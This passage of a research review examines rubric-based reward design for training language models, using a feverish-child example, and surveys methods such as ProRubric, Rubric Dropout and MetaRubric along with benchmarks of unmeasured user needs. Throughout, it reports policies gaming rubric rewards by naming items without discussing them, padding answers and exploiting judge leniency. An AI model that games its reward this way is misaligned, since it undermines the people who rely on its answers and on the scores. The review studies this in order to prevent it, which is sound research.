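A weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric that limits this compensation. Before training, a model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$, and $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, the reward is

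$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i\in I_k} |w_i|.$$

A group earns its full weight if the answer complies with every criterion in it, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose B (dose) and D (aspirin) form one group in the fever rubric, C (fluids) and E (plain language) form another, and A (warning signs) is in a group by itself. An answer that misses only the dose scores 12/17 with a weighted sum but 9/17 with groups, because it gets no credit for the aspirin warning without the dose.

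The answer with the false claim about brain damage would still score 17/17, since it meets every criterion. ProRubric therefore rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, such as "This fails if the answer frightens the parent with false claims." If the judge finds that fault, the answer gets no points for that group.

The researchers tested these incentives before training any policy. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how many points the reward changed:

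| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping stopped the reward for merely naming things. It barely penalized the needless test, which no criterion forbade, but ProRubric's failure clauses penalized it heavily. Removing the most important advice lowered all three rewards surprisingly little, given that a harmless paraphrase changed them by about 1 point.

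To measure the effect of training, the researchers used two sets of HealthBench criteria. The score on criteria written for each conversation resembles what the policy trained to improve. *Appropriateness* is the score on the shared consensus criteria, which cover matters such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets. These are averages over three training runs of Qwen3-4B, except for the untrained model:

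| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Conversation-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
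| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the conversation-specific score but halved appropriateness. In one case, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. The ProRubric policy met both in 5,300 characters. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness, because halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved it.

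The researchers dispute that missing criteria explain all of the lost appropriateness. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, and asking the judge for one overall grade recovered slightly more, so the way verdicts are combined also matters.

But the single-group version suggests that compensation isn't the whole explanation either. With one group, no criterion should be able to make up for another, yet appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. Perhaps the judge didn't penalize some failures when it was given one long description. If it did penalize them, most of the loss must have another cause, and missing criteria are an obvious candidate. Failure clauses, which address omissions directly, added only 2.3 points, about as much as scores varied between runs.

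Fine-tuning, a simpler method, did much better on this measure. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, using answers that RubricHub had selected, each the best of six samples by rubric score. Selecting from six samples exploits a rubric's gaps much less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning does. However, fine-tuning also lowered the larger Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points.

Other projects give no reward to answers that fail the most important criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about images. An answer gets zero reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. To reduce judge error, the system also uses ordinary software to check values such as times and numbers where possible. A model first extracts the value from the answer, without seeing the correct value, so it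 can't copy it. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models rewarded only for correct final answers, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the essential criteria.

The strictest rule gives a reward only if the answer meets every criterion in the rubric. In *AdvancedIF*, this rule gave an average score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for partial credit, although partial credit did better on one of the three types of task. None of these rules can penalise a fault that the criteria don't mention.

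### Rubric Dropout

A policy can exploit the same criterion at every training step. For example, it might learn to open each answer with a neat list because the judge then credits "well organised", whatever the list contains. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every step, always keeping at least three criteria. The judge scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

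On average, this leaves the relative importance of the criteria unchanged but makes the reward noisier. The noise is greatest for an answer whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. An answer that is better on many criteria keeps its lead whichever ones remain. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% on HealthBench Hard around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's scores for it kept rising, to 72%. The table shows Claude's average scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies late in training:

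| Criteria removed at each step | HealthBench Hard | ResearchQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Removing 60% of the criteria was worse than removing none in the medical test, perhaps because too few remained to cover an answer's quality. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

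Dropout works less well if criteria in a rubric overlap. If two criteria both reward neat lists and the method drops each one half the time, at least one remains 75% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so the reward for lists disappears half the time. It improved Claude's scores further at every model size.

Dropout helps mainly by slowing the decline in scores. In the medical test, peak scores were similar with and without it. In science, the policy without dropout peaked at 67.5, well above the 57.4 that the best dropout policy averaged later. A developer who could recognise the peak would therefore gain more by stopping training there, with or without dropout. The comparison used only one run per setting.

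Rubric Dropout can reduce a policy's reliance on the judge's mistakes, but it can't add a missing criterion. No training step will penalise the false claim about brain damage, however often the method resamples the fever rubric. The test scores also came from rubrics, so they would not reflect any fault that those rubrics omit.

### MetaRubric

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts with a basic judging error, which it calls *vacuous credit*. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

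In a test of how often graders credit a criterion without the required content, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers to delete everything that a credited criterion required, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, they credited it in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Removing the required content therefore lowered the rates, but by much less than it should have.

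MetaRubric asks the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest of the three counts. Two further scores apply to the whole answer. If $S$ is the rubric score, $U$ measures how well evidence supports the answer's claims overall and $Q$ is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision, the rubric reward is

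$$R = \min(S, U)\cdot\frac{1+Q}{2}.$$

The checks on each criterion address judge error, but $U$ and $Q$ can also catch faults that no criterion mentions. If the answer with the false claim about brain damage gets 0.7 for $U$ and 0.8 for $Q$, its reward falls from 1 to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. An accurate, concise answer that only lacks the aspirin warning could keep its full 14/17, or 0.82, so training would favour it. This works only if the judge recognises that the claim is false, and it does not catch faults such as a missing instruction on the time between doses.

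MetaRubric also changes one fact in each prompt to create a paired question, rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails. On most tasks, the reward also depends on how well a small model can answer factual questions using only the policy's answer. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, MetaRubric scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. The gain was 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, whose yes/no/maybe questions about medical research can be scored without a rubric.

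It is hard to tell how much of this comes from catching omissions. Removing the evidence checks and the cap $U$ together lowered the score by 1.2 points on HealthBench Hard and 2.6 on a dental imaging benchmark. Fan and Yoon kept $Q$ in every comparison, so its effect is unknown. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm without MetaRubric's changes, scored slightly higher than MetaRubric on HealthBench Hard with Qwen3-4B (13.3 against 13.0). With only one run per setting, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

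## User needs that rubrics leave unmeasured

A rubric is especially likely to omit needs that the user doesn't state, that arise only later in a conversation, that differ between people, or that are hard to turn into a yes/no question.

### Needs the user doesn't state

The parent of the feverish two-year-old asks only what to do, but anyone who follows the advice will need to know within hours how long to wait between doses of medicine. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, call a criterion *explicit* if it checks something the prompt asks for, and *implicit* if it covers what a well-informed person would expect anyway. For example, if a user asks for an explanation of a medical treatment, a criterion about side effects is implicit.

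Their benchmark tests "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. It has 101 prompts, some of them based on questions from user forums. One expert drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final edits. None of them used language models. The experts had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in every topic. Of the 2,593 criteria, about 39% are implicit and 28% explicit. The rest cover matters such as citations and style.

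People can therefore write down many implicit needs when asked to look for them. The benchmark measures how often systems miss the implicit needs its experts thought of, but not how many the experts missed.

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that implicit criteria accounted for 45% to 49% of the failures in an average task, depending on the system and how strictly the judge graded. Implicit criteria made up 39% of all criteria, so systems failed them only somewhat more often than the others. Most of the implicit criteria that systems failed were optional.

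The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives separate scores for newer systems on the same benchmark:

| System | Explicit criteria | Implicit criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76.4 | 60.3 |
| ChatGPT | 83.6 | 70.4 |
| Claude | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| LongCat | 87.0 | 79.5 |

These scores are weighted and include penalties, so they aren't simple pass rates. Every system still scores 7 to 16 points lower on implicit criteria. LongCat's developer ran the comparison, so LongCat's lead warrants some caution.

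LongCat plans what a report should cover before searching, which might help it identify unstated needs. On a smaller set of prompts, merging three plans instead of using one raised the implicit score from 82.2 to 87.1. But the score fell to 82.8 after one round of criticism and revision and rose to 88.0 after a second, so the gain from merging could be due to chance.

### Problems nobody points out

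Sometimes a user asks for the wrong thing because they haven't noticed what kind of problem they have. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models identify the problem, using 223 professional tasks whose prompts give no hint of it.

In one task, a manager wants a performance improvement plan, which sets out what an employee must do to keep their job, for a talented engineer whose behaviour has driven three colleagues to quit. The files show that he once sued an employer for wrongful termination and that he alone runs three critical systems. A conventional plan might tell him to take part in code reviews, but he could later argue in court that his colleagues refused to cooperate. The rubric therefore requires goals he can meet alone. It also requires the plan to have him document his systems, so that the company doesn't depend on him. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored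 zero.

A rubric based only on the manager's request would probably give such a plan high marks for clear goals and deadlines. KWBench avoids this by making about five criteria per task mandatory, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed them all on 27.9% of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria. Maloo reports that the same models could explain the relevant concept when asked directly, so they seem to have the knowledge but not apply it unprompted.

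The low pass rate partly reflects the strict rule, because occasional failures on single criteria compound. The standard is also largely Maloo's own. Practitioners reviewed the scenarios and the reasoning behind them, but Maloo alone chose the final criteria from drafts by three language models. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Maloo's method for finding the mandatory criteria is useful whatever the exact pass rate. He took the answer a model would typically give and asked what would go wrong if someone acted on it. For the fever question, this quickly brings up the time between doses.

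### Needs that arise during a conversation

Suppose the parent writes again two hours later: "He's still hot. Can I give him more?" A good reply depends on remembering which medicine the child has had and when. Even a complete rubric can't measure this if it scores only the first answer.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examines how well benchmarks cover such needs. Two trained coders read the documentation of 11 benchmarks and rated each on eight dimensions, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85. Most of the benchmarks score answers to fixed prompts, but four focus on interaction. CURATe tests whether a model remembers facts that affect a user's safety, and Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification. τ-bench tests agents that must follow a company's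 policies, and Common Ground tests collaboration over several rounds.

The table gives an invented example of each dimension and lists which of these four benchmarks got the top rating:

| Dimension | Example for the parent | Top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Handling unclear requests | Asks for the child's weight before giving a dose | Rifts |
| Control over the process | Lets the parent restrict the search to official guidance | None |
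| Help with verification | Shows where the dose comes from and how certain it is | None |
| Memory across turns | Remembers that the child has had paracetamol | CURATe, τ-bench, Common Ground |
| Shared understanding | Checks which medicine "the pink syrup" is | Rifts, Common Ground |
| Effort of repair | Fixes a misunderstanding without making the parent start again | Common Ground |
| Personalisation | Takes the child's allergy into account | CURATe |
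| Realistic workflow | Follows a clinic's rules on when to involve a nurse | τ-bench |

The largest gap is help with verification. None of the 11 benchmarks measures whether an answer helps the user check it, and neither do five others added later. Only τ-bench got even partial credit for user control over the process.

Rubrics may still be able to measure these qualities. The 11 benchmarks in the main audit don't include HealthBench or ResearchRubrics. ResearchRubrics has criteria on citations, which help readers check claims. HealthBench uses whole conversations as prompts, so its criteria can test whether a reply takes earlier messages into account. But the model writes only one reply, so the benchmark can't test how it would handle a misunderstanding it had caused.

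Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that no test of a model alone can show how a product will behave. They describe two medical tools that meet different needs although they are built on the same model. One passes the user's question straight to the model, while the other makes the model first ask about medical history, medication and allergies. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, instructions to help the user verify answers raised one model to the top rating on that dimension and had no effect on another model. A developer therefore has to score the finished product, with its instructions and tools, and can't assume that an instruction that works with one model will work with another.

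Some benchmarks penalise behaviour that a real user might want. In *LifeSearch*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on everyday and professional tasks. Two agents, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes asked a follow-up question instead of writing a report. Nobody was there to reply, so the run could end with no report to score. The researchers count this as a failure, which is reasonable when the task already contains everything the agent needs. But if a parent wants advice about a child and hasn't given the child's weight, asking for it may be the safest reply.

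### Needs that differ between people and cultures

A rubric usually applies one standard to everyone who might ask the question. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write rubrics for 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, roughly half on culture and half on language. Native speakers then graded 302 answers, and five model judges applied the same criteria. The paper shares some authors with *Beyond Fluency*, the Saudi dialect benchmark.

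GPT-5.4 was the most accurate judge, with scores that differed from the native speakers' by 10.2 percentage points on average. The other four were too lenient, by 2.0 to 6.6 points. All five were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. They struggled most with implicit cultural criteria, which require the judge to react as a native speaker would instead of looking for particular words.

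A rubric can include a cultural need and still not measure it if the judge doesn't recognise it. Abdoli and colleagues therefore consider self-contained criteria especially important for cultural questions. For instance, the criterion "Gives a suitable reply to condolences" should list the replies that Egyptians would accept. This is harder for tone or humour, where nobody can list every acceptable answer.

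The study doesn't show how much native speakers differ among themselves, because only one graded each answer. The Egyptian and Iraqi graders also differed in how strict they were, so the models' lower scores on Iraqi questions may not be entirely due to weaker knowledge.

People from the same culture also need different things. A parent who lives two hours from a hospital needs to leave earlier than one who lives next door, and a nurse needs less explanation than either. A developer could derive extra criteria from a person's earlier conversations, or by asking the person what matters before the model answers. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* does something similar with one reviewer's comments on research proposals.

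Personal criteria work best as additions to a shared rubric, because a user's history shows what they have asked for, which may not be what they need. For example, an answer about a sick child should still include the warning signs, even if the parent always wants short answers.

### Quality that is hard to divide into criteria

A lawyer may recognise a persuasive memo without being able to list what makes it persuasive. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics miss this kind of quality. It used 30 tasks, with their expert-written rubrics, from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. The researchers varied the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 to get answers at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then evaluated the answers both by scoring them with the rubrics and by choosing the better of two.

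For each task, the researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order of the three levels. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for the lawyers' choices and 0.150 for the rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring. Language models used as judges showed the same pattern.

The gap between lawyers and rubrics was much smaller on single judgments. The lawyers' choices scored 0.669 and the rubrics 0.542, where 0.5 is chance. Combining many judgments makes a small advantage larger. The dataset has about 51 choices per task, or 17 for each pair of levels if evenly spread. If each choice is independently right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. So 0.908 reflects the combined choices of a large group of lawyers rather than the reliability of one lawyer's choice.

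*SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, raises two objections to the design. First, the instructions that created the three levels made answers better or worse in every respect at once, whereas real answers often differ in which issues they cover, a difference that rubrics are good at detecting. Second, nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers beforehand. Many of the criteria may also have been saturated. If all three answers contained the required points and differed mainly in the quality of their arguments, a rubric that checks for those points would give them nearly the same score.

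The experiment is still strong evidence that these rubrics missed something lawyers could see, but it leaves open whether anyone could write criteria for it.

### Rubric scores and real outcomes

An expert's preference for an answer doesn't prove that the answer helped anyone. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with later purchases on a Chinese matchmaking platform, which sells subscriptions to parents who want to find a partner for an adult child. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 60 sales conversations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. In 25 of them, the parent later bought a subscription.

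| Quality | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Memory of the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the first two qualities correlated significantly with sales after correction for multiple tests. The total score had a weaker correlation than either, apparently because it also counts qualities that have little to do with sales. However, with 60 conversations, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, and the researchers didn't test whether the total's correlation is really weaker.

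They also tried new weights, with 40% on pacing and none on memory, which raised the total's correlation to 0.35. An earlier pilot with 14 conversations had suggested these weights, so they weren't chosen just to fit the 60. In a stricter test, they chose weights using three-quarters of the conversations and tried them on the rest. These weights beat equal ones in three of four rounds, but the results varied widely.

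All 60 conversations were with human agents, so the findings may not apply to chatbots. It is also unclear whether good pacing causes sales, since a parent who already wants to buy will rarely object, and that makes the agent's pacing look good.

A rubric could predict sales perfectly and still miss what parents need. Chen and colleagues report that the human agents routinely created a sense of urgency and that some elderly parents bought on impulse late at night. In half of the successful conversations they examined, trust broke down after the purchase, and many of these parents mentioned refunds. A rubric tuned to predict sales could easily reward this pressure and would count a conversation as a failure if the parent sensibly decided not to buy.

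Other outcomes have similar problems. Most children recover from a fever whatever advice their parents get, so recovery would be weak evidence that the model's answer was good. Whether the parent gave a safe dose would be better evidence, but a developer would rarely find out.

### The case for writing needs down

Most of these needs can go into a rubric once someone has noticed them. KWBench already does this with its mandatory criteria, and ResearchRubrics with its implicit ones. A developer could also turn the audit's eight dimensions into criteria for whole conversations. Even tact can be partly checked, with a criterion such as "Doesn't blame the parent for waiting to ask".

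Criteria need careful wording, and a language model's edits can make them worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand their experts' criteria with qualifications and examples, agreement between human and model judges fell from a macro-F1 of 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. However, adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 1 to 3 points.

Comparisons measure overall quality but don't show the reasons for it. If a doctor prefers one answer about a fever to another, a developer can't tell whether the reason was the dose, the tone or the length. Model judges also tend to favour longer answers, or whichever answer comes first. With a rubric, the developer can see which criterion an answer failed and argue about whether that criterion belongs in the rubric.

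Developers can combine rubrics with pairwise comparison by having a judge compare two answers with the rubric in view. On US law exams, this worked about as well as scoring each answer separately, according to *SoK*. The review also proposes comparing each answer with fixed examples and giving a reason for every criterion, but nobody has tested this.

### Finding the missing needs

Real questions are one place to look for unmeasured needs. *ResearchRubrics* took ideas from forums, and *LifeSearch* started from requests that paid crowd workers wrote. But benchmark developers often remove the most revealing questions. Wang and colleagues discarded requests with unclear intent or too little context, and experts rewrote the rest to make the requirements explicit. This makes scoring fairer, but a message like "My baby has a fever" might be discarded or rewritten. The audit found a similar loss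 in Arena-Hard, which selects prompts from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena got partial credit on four of the eight dimensions and Arena-Hard on only one.

What users do after reading an answer can also show what a rubric misses. If many parents next ask when they can give more medicine, the rubric probably needs a criterion on the time between doses. If people keep deleting the first paragraph of drafted emails, the rubric may be rewarding an introduction they don't want. Complaints are useful too, but the people who complain aren't typical. In one KWBench task, 80% of the departing customers who answered a company's survey blamed the price, but only 15% of those leaving had answered. People also can't complain about a problem they haven't noticed, as with the manager who asked for a conventional performance plan.

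A more systematic method is to compare rubric scores with overall preferences:

1. Experts or users choose between pairs of whole answers without seeing the rubric.
2. The developer finds the pairs where the rubric gives a tie or favours the other answer.
3. The people who chose explain their reasons.
4. The developer writes a criterion for any reason that the rubric doesn't cover and tests it on new pairs.

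Suppose two fever answers both score 17/17, but most parents prefer the second because it gives the dose in millilitres of syrup, so they don't have to calculate it from the child's weight. This is a real need that a criterion can easily express. Other disagreements between scores and preferences will come from mistakes by the judge, badly chosen weights or a preference for longer answers, so not all of them should lead to new criteria. JudgmentBench includes both scores and choices for the same tasks, so researchers could try the method there.

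This check is still needed when overall agreement is high. In *LifeSearch*, people ranked seven systems' reports on 30 tasks, and their overall ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the rubric-based ranking. But overall rankings can match even if the two methods disagree about many individual reports. The people also ranked the reports on accuracy, completeness and formatting, which the rubrics already covered, so they had little reason to consider anything else.

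It also matters who chooses. A doctor is more likely to notice a wrong dose, while a parent is more likely to notice that the advice is impossible to follow at three in the morning with a screaming child. A developer who asks only one of them will miss some problems the other would have noticed.
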